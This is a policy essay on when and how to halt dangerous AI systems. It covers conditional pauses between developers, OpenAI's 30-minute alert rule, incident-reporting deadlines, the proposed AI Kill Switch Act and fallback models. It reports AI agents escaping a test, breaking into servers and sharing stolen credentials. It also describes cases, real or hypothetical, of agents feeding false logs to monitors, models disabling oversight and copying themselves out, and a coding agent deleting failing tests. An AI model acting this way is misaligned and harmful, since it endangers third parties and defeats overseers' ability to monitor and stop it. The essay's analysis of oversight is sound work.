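Some people think a developer should stop work on a dangerous system even if a rival then builds a worse one. The calculation above counts risk no matter who causes it. A developer that counts only the risk it is responsible for would stop, because continuing has a 60% chance of imposing a 5% risk, or 3% overall, on people who never agreed to it, and stopping imposes none. We don't usually let someone sell a dangerous product just because a competitor's is worse, and Anthropic's 2023 footnote applied the same principle to AI.

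This position also has practical advantages. A company that follows it doesn't have to guess how rivals will respond, and can't exempt itself by underestimating the danger it poses. If every developer followed the rule, the danger would end. Mowshowitz fears that without it, pointing to worse competitors will become an almost universal excuse for going ahead. Karnofsky himself accepts that there could be reasons to pause alone that do not depend on the consequences.

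If other developers don't adopt the rule, the public faces more risk. In the example, a developer that refuses to take part raises everyone's risk from 9% to 15%, and knowing which company refused would not help the victims of a catastrophe. Supporters of the rule can reply that the 15% is only a guess, whereas the developer directly controls its own contribution. This reply is most persuasive when the rival's risk is uncertain and the developer's own risk is large, and least persuasive when the developer is clearly safer and its rival is certain to continue.

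### Halting on condition that others do

A developer can offer to stop if its rival does. The risk stays at 9% if the rival refuses and falls to 2% if it accepts. With a 30% chance of acceptance, the offer reduces the expected risk to 6.9%, while stopping first with the same chance of being followed would raise it to 11.1%. The 46% threshold does not apply to an offer, because the developer gives up nothing until the rival agrees. Stopping first is better only if it is much more persuasive, which it might be, since an offer is easy to make.

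Anthropic's appendix is a weak version of such an offer. It commits the company to match its competitors' protections, but not to stop when they stop, and it applies only if every relevant competitor has strong protections. If there were five competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of being able to prove that its protections are strong, all five would succeed only about a third of the time. Karnofsky describes the appendix as a signal of intentions rather than a solution to the coordination problem. He doesn't want the company to bind itself to conditions it can't check.

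He also doubts that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which every developer would prefer a joint halt but is tempted to cheat. If some companies would rather race than stop together, no offer will persuade them and only a government can stop them. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor. If they mean it, at least two leading developers might accept a joint slowdown, and it would be worth proposing one to each other even if other companies refused.

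The best-known call for a coordinated halt is a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and that governments should step in if they refused. No leading laboratory announced such a pause. The letter had no means of enforcement, and it gave laboratories no way to make their own pause conditional on the others pausing or to check whether the others had.

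### Checking that a rival has stopped

An agreement to halt can be worth making even if compliance can't be checked perfectly. If the careful developer stops and the rival secretly continues, the risk is again 15%. In the example, a joint halt is therefore safer than continuing as long as the chance of cheating is below about 54%. Detecting cheating quickly matters more than detecting it perfectly, because a developer that discovers it within two weeks can restart from its last checkpoint with most of its position intact. The parties could begin with a two-week halt and renew it only if the checks succeed.

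Outsiders can see a large data center and estimate how much electricity it uses, but they cannot tell from this what the chips are doing. The same machines can train a model or answer customers' questions. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to distinguish from ordinary use because in both cases the model spends much of its time generating answers. A halt that stops training but lets products continue, as OpenAI's did, is therefore harder to verify from outside than one that switches everything off.

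Inspectors would need a list of each developer's large computing sites, including rented ones, and records of the jobs that ran there. They could check those records against electricity use and the traffic between chips, which is usually heavier when thousands of chips train one model together. They would also need to talk to staff without managers present, and staff who reported a secret run would need protection. Small experiments would still be easy to hide, so an agreement should cover only runs large enough for inspectors to find.

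Such access exposes trade secrets, and in the race model, rivals who learn that they are nearly level may cut safety to get ahead. An independent inspector could avoid most of this by telling the other parties only whether a developer had complied. Anthropic also thinks third parties should ultimately decide whether each developer's safety case is good enough, and that countries should align their standards. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether its own conditions apply. An inspector could supply that information, but no company can give an inspector the right to enter a rival's data centers.

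## Alerts that nobody can resolve in time

A developer can spend months deciding whether to pause when its rivals won't, but its staff may have less than an hour to act when one of its agents seems to be breaking into a server. OpenAI announced a rule for that situation on August 18, 2026. After a top-priority alert, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

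### How the 30-minute rule works

Detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or piece of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which search the model's actions and written reasoning for signs of unauthorized access, data theft or destructive behavior. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting the activity. The teams then have another 30 minutes, so a pause may come an hour after the first detection.

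Agents can do a lot in an hour. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, the company's agents extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server at 4:38 a.m. on July 11 and shared stolen credentials with one another 26 minutes later.

The monitoring covers reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, it covers all tool use inside OpenAI. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI does not plan to pass the computing overhead of about 20% on to customers and has not said how much of its computing it monitors. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the total overhead.

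SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes the pause as "required", but OpenAI calls it "expected". A person still has to pause the run, so by default it continues if nobody answers the alert.

OpenAI is working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically when staff don't respond within a short time. Its eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It told two members of Congress in September that its engineers were developing such capabilities, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026).

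Stopping everything can also take much longer than deciding to stop. On July 20, OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. On July 23, it reported that it had shut down all work involving the agents' model family, but it found and shut down one more version on July 29. The company is now building tools to halt evaluations across all its systems by type of task or agent.

### The alert that staff answered in June

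OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the intrusion. But a page would not by itself have halted anything. The company had already received a relevant alert two weeks earlier, on June 27, when a security tool detected something scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using an improvised message board and moving through the network. They advised that nobody needed to stop the evaluation.

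If that alert had received top priority under the new rule, the same staff should have paused the evaluation, because they had confirmed that the activity was real. The rule's main strength is that staff no longer have to show that a halt is necessary, which is difficult when nobody has seen the behavior before.

The rule does less to prevent a premature restart. After another alert on July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a server, so the responders took it offline. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the public internet the next day. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) raises the question of why OpenAI had still not added enough monitoring after learning that its agents had gained internet access. The announcement of the 30-minute rule set no conditions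 for a restart, though OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can approve one.

### Ten pauses, eight of them needless

Suppose a company's monitors raise 100 top-priority alerts a month, and 2 of them are real. Staff clear 90 of the 98 false alerts in time and never mistakenly clear a real one. They pause for each of the remaining ten alerts, and eight of those pauses are needless.

If staff check an alert for half an hour and still can't resolve it, the probability that it is real rises from 2% to 20%. If nobody checks the alert, the probability stays at 2%. An automatic shutdown triggered because nobody responded is therefore more likely to be a mistake than a pause ordered by staff who investigated and remained unsure.

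The harm from a needless pause depends on what it stops. The figures here are invented, and the table assumes that each pause lasts six hours. In the middle column, the pause idles 100,000 chips that cost $3 an hour each. In the last column, it cuts off a service that helps 200 hospitals find their most urgent scans, and one patient suffers serious harm for every 1,000 hours that a hospital goes without it.

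| | Training run | Hospital service |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one pause | $1.8 million | 1.2 patients harmed |
| Cost of the eight needless pauses | $14.4 million | About 10 patients harmed |
| Cost of all ten pauses | $18 million | 12 patients harmed |
| Harm each real alert must threaten for the pauses to be worthwhile | $9 million | 6 patients |

The developer pays for the idle chips and can resume training from a checkpoint. An agent that may be attacking another company could also easily cause a loss of $9 million. OpenAI may have spent that much on computing just to investigate the July attack, according to estimates Forlini reported, and that excludes whatever Hugging Face lost.

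The hospital service is different because halting it would harm patients, who had no part in the decision. Even so, a fairly low chance that the alert is real would be enough to justify halting. If a real alert meant that the model was helping someone attack a power grid, far more than six people would be in danger, and people who would stop a dangerous system regardless of what depends on it would be right to stop this one.

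However, hospitals could switch to an older model during a pause. If it prevented 90% of the harm that pausing causes, the eight needless pauses would injure about one patient a month instead of ten. The pauses would remove just as much danger, as long as the older model didn't have the same fault.

Stopping a single task may be enough. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also monitors customers' use of Astra with tools, and the monitor can stop activity without waiting for staff. People using ChatGPT or Codex may get a chance to review the action and continue, but in software built on OpenAI's programming interface, which a hospital system would normally use, the task simply stops. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

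The example assumes that staff perform better than they might in practice. Someone who has cleared 90 false alerts in a month may clear the next one out of habit, especially knowing that a pause will idle 100,000 chips. If staff mistakenly cleared one of the two real alerts, the pauses would prevent only half as much harm, and staff might not notice the mistake until the damage was done. Alerts can also arrive together, as requests for help did during the San Francisco blackout. A team that can clear nine in ten false alerts over a month may clear hardly any if a network fault sets off thirty at once.

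Even a very accurate monitor can keep producing false alerts when it watches enough activity. An earlier OpenAI monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions by internal coding agents, according to AINews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. At that volume, one false alarm per million sessions would produce dozens of false alarms. The monitor also caught every incident that employees had reported and others they had missed, so relying on employees alone would be worse.

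### Telling someone is not stopping something

Staff who can't decide whether an alert justifies stopping a run can still warn someone about it. The two decisions are easy to confuse because the same alert prompts both, but a warning is much less disruptive than a halt. The run continues while staff pass on the warning, and they can withdraw it if it turns out to be wrong.

Suppose passing on an alert costs $5,000 in staff time, and one alert in fifty is real. Passing alerts on is worthwhile if early notice of a real problem would save more than $250,000. If pausing the training run for six hours costs $1.8 million, pausing on every alert is worthwhile only if it would save more than $90 million when the problem is real.

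Sending a warning is usually a better default than staying silent, because it lets managers decide whether to continue. The leaders handling OpenAI's July 5 incident did not know about the message board that one team had seen in May and on-call staff had seen in June, although telling them would not have required stopping anything.

The same silence affected Hugging Face. The day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. The companies made the connection three days later, when credentials OpenAI had found among its agents' files matched ones stolen from Hugging Face. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, that was roughly ten days after the attack. OpenAI could not have told Hugging Face about the connection before discovering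 it, but its staff had known important parts of the story for weeks.

A company could automatically send any top-priority alert still unresolved after 30 minutes to a senior manager. Anyone who wanted to hold an alert back would have to give their name and a reason.

### Deadlines for telling the government

Companies must also report some warnings externally. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all set deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

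| Rule | In force | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days for a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | 72 hours for a critical safety incident |
| EU code of practice | Since August 2025, for companies that sign it | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm |

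The EU's AI Act itself requires only that developers report serious incidents "without undue delay". OpenAI has signed the whole code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

The differences between the deadlines could have mattered in July. If all three rules had applied to the June 27 alert, New York's would have required a report by June 30 and the European code by July 2, both more than a week before the agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 12, the day after the break-in.

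The alert probably did not qualify under any of these rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that the European duties begin once a company puts a model on the market, and the model that led the attack was for internal use. In California, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a model that deceives its developer can count separately. The rules were written for incidents, and an unresolved alert may not be one, so for the first hours the public depends on the company's own rules.

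### What a warning can cost

Officials can receive more warnings than they can check. Suppose five developers each get 100 alerts a month and forward all of them to a government office. Ten of the 500 are real. The office has four analysts who each check one alert per working day, so they get through about 80 a month and can expect to reach only one or two of the real ones. If each developer first spends half an hour on every alert and forwards only the ten it can't clear, the office receives 50 and can check them all. But the office then depends on the developers not to clear a real alert by mistake, so it should also inspect a random sample of the ones they dismissed.

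If a warning about an unrepaired flaw leaks, attackers can learn where to look. The sender can reduce this risk by first giving the details only to whoever can fix the flaw. On July 6, OpenAI privately told JFrog about a flaw in JFrog's software that OpenAI's agents had exploited.

Secrecy can also protect a company from criticism. Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui asked OpenAI for a log of the July attack and did not get it, which Casar called "deeply concerning". Such a log may well contain passwords and working attack methods, so OpenAI had reason not to send Congress a copy. That would not prevent OpenAI from letting investigators read it under supervision, as it did when METR and Redwood Research examined its agents' transcripts at its offices.

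The recipient of an alert may overreact. Amazon's warning to officials about Fable 5 helped cause two models to be withdrawn the next day, one of which lacked the safeguards that Amazon's researchers had bypassed. Developers may also fear investigation. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, and other states told it to preserve documents. These steps are reasonable, but they give a company's lawyers a reason to advise saying as little as possible.

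A legal deadline changes that advice, because a company can then be penalized for staying silent. Separating the office that receives early warnings from the one that punishes also helps. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA instead of directly to the aviation regulator, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. An AI company might report an unresolved alert sooner to an office that could not switch off its products. That office would still need to pass on an urgent danger to someone with the power to switch them off.

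### When staff disagree or don't answer

OpenAI's rule settles some disagreements indirectly. If the research team considers an alert false but the safety team isn't sure, the two teams have not conclusively cleared it, so they should pause. The announcement doesn't specify who gives the order, and OpenAI's technical report lists the power to pause, isolate systems and approve a restart among the matters the company still has to clarify.

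For a training run, any one of the three teams should be able to order a pause. Suppose each team dismisses 97% of false alerts but also 10% of real ones. If one team decides alone, the company has about three needless pauses a month and misses a real alert about once every five months. If any team can order a pause and their mistakes are independent, needless pauses rise to about nine a month, which costs about $10 million more a month, but the company almost never misses a real alert. The extra cost is worthwhile if a missed alert would cause more than about $50 million of damage. The true benefit is smaller, because the teams see the same evidence and will often make the same mistake.

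Restarting should be harder than pausing. The team whose project is waiting should not approve the restart alone, and whoever approves it should be able to explain what caused the alert, which OpenAI could not have done on July 7.

No single engineer should be able to cut 200 hospitals off from a model after half an hour's investigation. But an on-call engineer could be allowed to stop one task, remove the model's internet access or switch customers to an older version. A full shutdown should need approval from a senior manager, with one on duty at all hours and a deputy who can act if the manager doesn't answer.

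If nobody answers, the alert still has only a 2% chance of being real, and the threatened damage needed to justify stopping is ten times higher. An automatic six-hour pause of the training run is worthwhile only if a real alert threatens more than $90 million of damage. A test of hacking ability with the safeguards removed could plausibly do that much harm, but a run with no tools or network connection almost certainly could not. OpenAI is right to begin with evaluations, since no customer depends on them.

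For the hospital service, an automatic shutdown would be worthwhile only if a real alert meant danger to more than 60 people. Switching to the older model, if it is ready to take over, lowers that threshold to six. The automatic response should therefore be to switch models unless the alert points to a much larger danger.

Making sure that somebody answers would be cheaper still. If one alert in ten went unanswered and each set off an automatic pause of the training run, the pauses would cost $18 million a month. A second person on call who answered half of those alerts would save the company about $8 million a month, far more than that person's salary.

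## Laws that would let governments order a shutdown

Officials may want to stop a model themselves if its developer clears a real alert by mistake or decides to carry on despite it. Congress has not agreed on a federal framework for AI, so officials have to rely on state laws and general-purpose statutes, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In June, the Commerce Department resorted to export controls. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create a power designed for stopping models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

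In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. He will then join the House Democratic leadership, which would help him if he has to reintroduce it.

### Whom the bill covers and what triggers an order

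The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would update these definitions within 90 days and then every year. Lieu said in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that the bill as written does not cover open-weight models, because people can change them however they like after downloading them.

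The revenue test could exempt the newest models if it applies to each model separately. Fable 5 would then have been exempt on June 12, because it had launched three days earlier and had no revenue from 2025. If the test instead applies to all of a company's large models together, Anthropic would have met it. CISA could specify in its rules which reading applies.

The homeland security secretary, acting through CISA's director, could issue an order after determining that one of four kinds of incident has occurred:

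- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the damage reaches $100 million.
- It conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

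Only the second requires any harm, so officials could act early on the others. But the fourth is very broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, but that wouldn't justify shutting down the model for every customer.

In other ways the trigger is narrow. A credible warning is not enough, because an incident must already have happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Rep. Ted Lieu's office said in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) that the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face attack and the June recall, but it might not have applied to either. Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The government could reply that the agents left the test when they escaped, and that one of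 the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market. The bill would be harder to apply to the June recall, because officials had a report of a jailbreak and a suspicion about foreign access, and neither is on the bill's list.

### From a speed limit to a shutdown

Companies covered by the bill would have to be able to stop a model from producing answers, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. CISA would also have to consider requiring milder measures for when there is credible evidence that an incident may happen. The bill's term for this range of measures is a "graduated deployment-corrections framework".

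The idea goes back to *Deployment corrections*, a 2023 paper by O'Brien, Ee and Williams for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They borrowed from how cybersecurity teams respond to incidents and divided the ways of restricting a released model into five groups. The bill uses their term and most of their measures.

| Proposal in the 2023 paper | Example | Closest measure in the bill |
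|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block some users, or serve only an approved list | Suspend an account, user or pattern of use |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Throttle the model's speed, access or computing power |
| Restrict capabilities | Filter answers or limit independent action | Disable or restrict a capability |
| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications | None, though suspending a pattern of use comes close |
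| Shut down | Withdraw the model, cut its power or delete it | Suspend the model or shut it down |
| Prepare fallbacks | Return to an older model, ordinary software or people | Move dependent work to a backup or an earlier version |

O'Brien and colleagues use hypothetical cases to show how the decision to restrict access to a model depends on the danger. In one, a company raises its limit on prompts per hour, which makes more powerful agents possible, and people misuse them. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers in areas such as emergency services and energy. In another, attackers get around a model's filters faster than its developer can repair them. The developer considers exempting the same kinds of customers but cuts off their access too, because the attackers could break into their accounts.

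Under the bill, CISA must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, such as power and water, when it writes the rules on shutdown capability. The section on emergency orders does not repeat that duty. An order need only be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", so the secretary must weigh the measure against the incident but need not consider the harm the measure would do. The company must tell users how the order might affect them, but only as soon as practicable, which could be after the model has stopped.

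One reason to keep the duty out of the emergency section is that an official who has to study every dependent hospital before acting may act too late. Companies could also protect a dangerous model by getting utilities to rely on it. But the secretary could order the halt first, then record within 24 hours what it is likely to disrupt and why a milder measure would not work. This would not delay the halt, and it would give a court a record to review, which the California court lacked when it judged the Pentagon's action against Anthropic.

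### What happens when officials stall

A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The secretary then has five days to answer, and under the bill, no answer counts as a refusal.

Suppose the secretary orders a shutdown at 9 a.m. on a Monday, and the company petitions just before the deadline on Wednesday morning, with evidence that it has repaired the fault. If nobody at the department reads the petition, it fails by 9 a.m. the next Monday and the model stays off.

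The company can also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The court could presumably suspend the order while it considers the case, but the bill does not require it to, and it sets no expiry date for the order. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the same court took 170 days to rule after refusing a suspension. If a shutdown cost customers an assumed $5 million a day, a wait that long would cost them $850 million.

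This default has a better basis than a keep-alive signal, because somebody looked at the evidence before ordering the halt. Refusal is also the safer default for a full restart. If silence meant approval, a company could file thousands of pages on a Friday and restart a dangerous model because government staff had not finished reading.

The evidence behind a shutdown order gets older every day, and officials' silence does not add to it. Congress could let each order expire after, say, 14 days unless the secretary renews it with written reasons. When an order expired, either the model would return only for approved essential customers or an older model would replace it. An official who still believed in the danger could renew the order in an hour. If officials forgot about the order, hospitals would at least regain access to a model.

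The bill backs an order with penalties of up to $20 million a day. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so defying an order for a short time might cost it less than complying. The secretary must also hold a hearing before imposing the penalty. The attorney general's power under the bill to go to court may be more effective in an emergency.

### A weaker model on standby

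A law could require each provider to keep a fallback, an older or simpler model that people trust more, and a tested plan for moving customers to it. This would make a shutdown easier to order and less disruptive for customers. The requirement is usually compared to the rule that hospitals must have backup power. If a model that watches company networks for intruders seemed to be helping the intruders, its developer would move that work to the previous model within minutes and investigate.

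The bill requires CISA only to consider whether companies must be able to move dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that businesses would need another model they can switch to immediately, and TechTarget advises their technology chiefs to cover government interventions in contracts with suppliers. O'Brien and colleagues propose that developers write fallback plans into their contracts and that customers keep backups for critical uses.

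*Capacity* is the easiest problem if the fallback comes from the same developer, because the old model can run on the chips the new one was using. This fails if agents have taken control of those machines or if officials have ordered the whole site to stop. Customers then have to go elsewhere. Suppose the developer handles 100 million requests an hour, and its closest rival handles 80 million with 85% of its machines busy. The rival can take about 14 million more. If all the developer's customers arrive at once, only about one hospital request in seven gets through. If 5 million of the requests come from hospitals, utilities and emergency services, the rival can serve all of them by putting them first, but someone has to draw up the list of priority customers before the emergency.

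*Compatibility* is harder to arrange, because customers have often built their software around one particular model. As O'Brien and colleagues note, some substitutions cannot work, because a model with a lower length limit has to reject every prompt that exceeds it. Providers could find many of these failures in advance by sending a random 1% of each willing customer's requests to the fallback model every week and reporting the errors. These customers would get slightly worse answers to those requests. Where even that is unacceptable, a customer could send the fallback copies of the requests and discard its answers.

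The most serious problem is that both models may have the same fault. Developers often train successive models on similar data with similar methods, so if the new model tends to deceive, the old one may too, without anyone having noticed. In the third of O'Brien and colleagues' invented cases, a model secretly takes over computing power meant for other users. The security team shuts it down at about 5 a.m., while the chief executive is asleep, and does not restore any earlier model until it has tested for the same behavior.

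The table uses invented figures. A full shutdown causes $200 million of disruption. Switching to the developer's older model would reduce that to $20 million, but that model has a 30% chance of sharing the fault. A rival's model has only a 5% chance of sharing it, but fits customers' software less well, so switching to it causes $60 million of disruption. A fallback that shares the fault is assumed to be as dangerous as the original.

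| Response | Total expected cost if the danger is $500 million | Total expected cost if the danger is $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model running | $500 million | $5 billion |
| Switch to the developer's older model | $170 million | $1.52 billion |
| Switch to a rival's model | $85 million | $310 million |
| Shut down with no replacement | $200 million | $200 million |

Either fallback is better than a shutdown without one if the danger is the smaller of the two. If it is the larger, even a 5% chance that the replacement has the same fault is too high, and the developer should accept the full disruption until someone has tested the replacement. This assumes that a weaker model with the same flaw would do as much damage, which is pessimistic because it can usually do less. Still, a fallback rule should not require a company to switch to an untested model. Some uses should not rely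 on a backup at all. O'Brien and colleagues note that it may be safer to limit AI's role from the start in work such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

### When the developer has no switch

All these measures assume that somebody can control the model. An escaped agent may be running on machines its developer doesn't know about. Powerful systems run across many computers, so "there's no single plug to pull", as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) puts it.

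*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sets out the options for stopping an AI incident. People can intervene in the software, the network or the hardware, narrowly or broadly at each level. For example, they can block one internet address or many, and disconnect one chip or a whole data center. Broad measures usually do more collateral damage. Blocking access may be enough to stop a criminal from misusing a commercial model, but an escaped agent may call for several broad measures at once. Officials therefore have to know where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, and who controls that measure, which may be a cloud or network company that the AI Kill Switch Act does not cover.

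Cutting the electricity is the broadest option. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do it quickly within the law. The paper places it last of six steps, after detection, cutting the agent's network access and credentials, a shutdown by the developer, a shutdown by the data center's operator, and forcing network companies to disconnect the site.

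In one hypothetical case, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking and runs it in rented data-center space. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals, and creates new credentials for itself. It sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's developer cannot help because it has no control over this copy. The AI Kill Switch Act might not help either, since the firm could easily earn less from the system than the Act's $500 million threshold.

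Officials would first have to find the machines running the agent. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so many smaller and less visible sites could host the agent. Officials would then need legal authority to shut it down. If private firms don't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic option is a court order, which takes time. Even with an order, cutting grid power may not stop the agent, because data centers have their own backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid.

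In a national catastrophe, officials might ignore the legal obstacles, as the paper acknowledges. The physical obstacles would remain, and an agent that can copy itself elsewhere before anyone can issue an order would survive the power cut. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. That is a little unfair to Lieu's bill, which requires companies to build and maintain the means to stop their systems, but it is right about copies outside the companies' control.

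### California, Europe and Britain

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to build in a shutdown capability before they began training. Lieu's bill, by contrast, covers only models that companies already offer to customers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it singled out large models without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. On September 18, 2026, Newsom issued an executive order to "advance the creation of an AI kill switch", which Feldgoise and colleagues list among the recent proposals. An executive order can direct state agencies, but it cannot by itself impose SB 1047's requirements on companies.

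The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to stop "in a safe state", which addresses what happens after the stop, as the emergency section of Lieu's bill does not. But that requirement governs how people oversee a particular system, such as one that screens patients, and gives no official the power to shut down a frontier model in an emergency. A separate part of the Act lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

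Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that Britain's government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. The argument in the headline is that superintelligent systems created in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway. Britain could order companies to cut off British users, but a model running in Texas would keep serving everyone else. British hospitals and businesses would face the full disruption of a halt, while the order would avert only the danger that depends on access from Britain.

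### Who should hold the power

Supporters argue that nobody should have to trust that a company has a working shutdown switch. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says that no law guarantees developers can shut down a system that escapes their control. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute cites controlled tests in which advanced models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Lieu's office also reports a poll in which 86% of voters wanted a guaranteed shutdown capability, which is different from wanting a particular administration to control it.

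A government can also reach several companies at once. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter controls, warns that a developer who spots a danger in a rival's system might need hours or days to find the right people and persuade them to stop it. The concern is realistic, since Hugging Face and OpenAI took days to work out that they were dealing with the same incident. The bill would help less than it could because it gives companies 15 days to report an incident to the department.

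*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier with Lisa Klaassen, 2026) objects that lawmakers have left "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Lieu's bill names the official and the incidents, but its definition of loss of control is loose enough to cover much ordinary AI misbehavior. An administration that wanted to punish a company could probably find an example. This fear has some basis, since the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic. Under the bill, the secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but does not need their agreement. The public could not use freedom-of-information laws to obtain confidential evidence that a company submitted. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no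 deadline.

A remote switch also gives attackers a target. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers to lock out its operators. A shutdown system that depends on those passwords would fail in such an emergency. If outsiders can trigger the system too easily, they can take a model away from every hospital that uses it at once. Requiring two people to approve a full shutdown would reduce the second risk, and keeping the controls on a separate network would reduce both.

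The government already has a good deal of this power. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that the June recall exposed an enormous power over frontier AI with no coherent rules for using it. The bill's required findings, consultation and right of appeal would be an improvement, but it leaves the export rules unchanged. An official who could not show that an incident had occurred could still send a company the kind of letter Anthropic received in June. To limit the power as well as grant it, Congress would have to bar officials from using export controls as a substitute for an emergency shutdown order.

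## How the safer default differs for training, deployment and escalation

The AI Kill Switch Act would give officials one set of powers over every model it covers, but the halts of the past year had little in common. They stopped cars, research, training runs and finished models, and harmed people as different as a developer's shareholders and a patient waiting for an ambulance. The table compares eight cases and leaves out the Act, which is still a bill.

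| Case | What stopped | Who depended on it | Fallback | Did others keep the ability? | How reversible | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars in San Francisco | Cars waiting for remote help | Passengers, other drivers, emergency crews | Remote workers, who were overloaded | Not relevant | Most cars drove on by themselves | Possibly fewer crashes, but serious delays for emergency crews |
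| Recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Two finished models | The public for three days; vetted defenders, some since April | Good for Fable 5, weaker for Mythos 5 | Yes, for what Amazon demonstrated | Fully, within weeks | A stricter filter and closer government testing, but little danger averted |
| Claude in the US military | A model in use since 2024 | Analysts, commanders, contractors | Rival models that still needed testing | Not relevant, since officials feared the supplier | Slowly, because software had to change | Less risk from future versions, which refusing updates would also have reduced |
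| Hugging Face's investigation | Help with reading attack logs | The investigators | An open-weight model | Yes | Easily, by switching models | No known benefit |
| Research on breaking ciphers | Work at up to three companies | Nobody directly, though defenders need the warnings | None | Possibly, in China | Research can resume, but nobody can recall a stolen method | Unknown |
| OpenAI's training pauses | Training of unreleased models | Its own researchers | Older models stayed on sale | Yes, at rivals that kept training | Almost fully, from checkpoints | Stronger controls, though another agent escaped in September |
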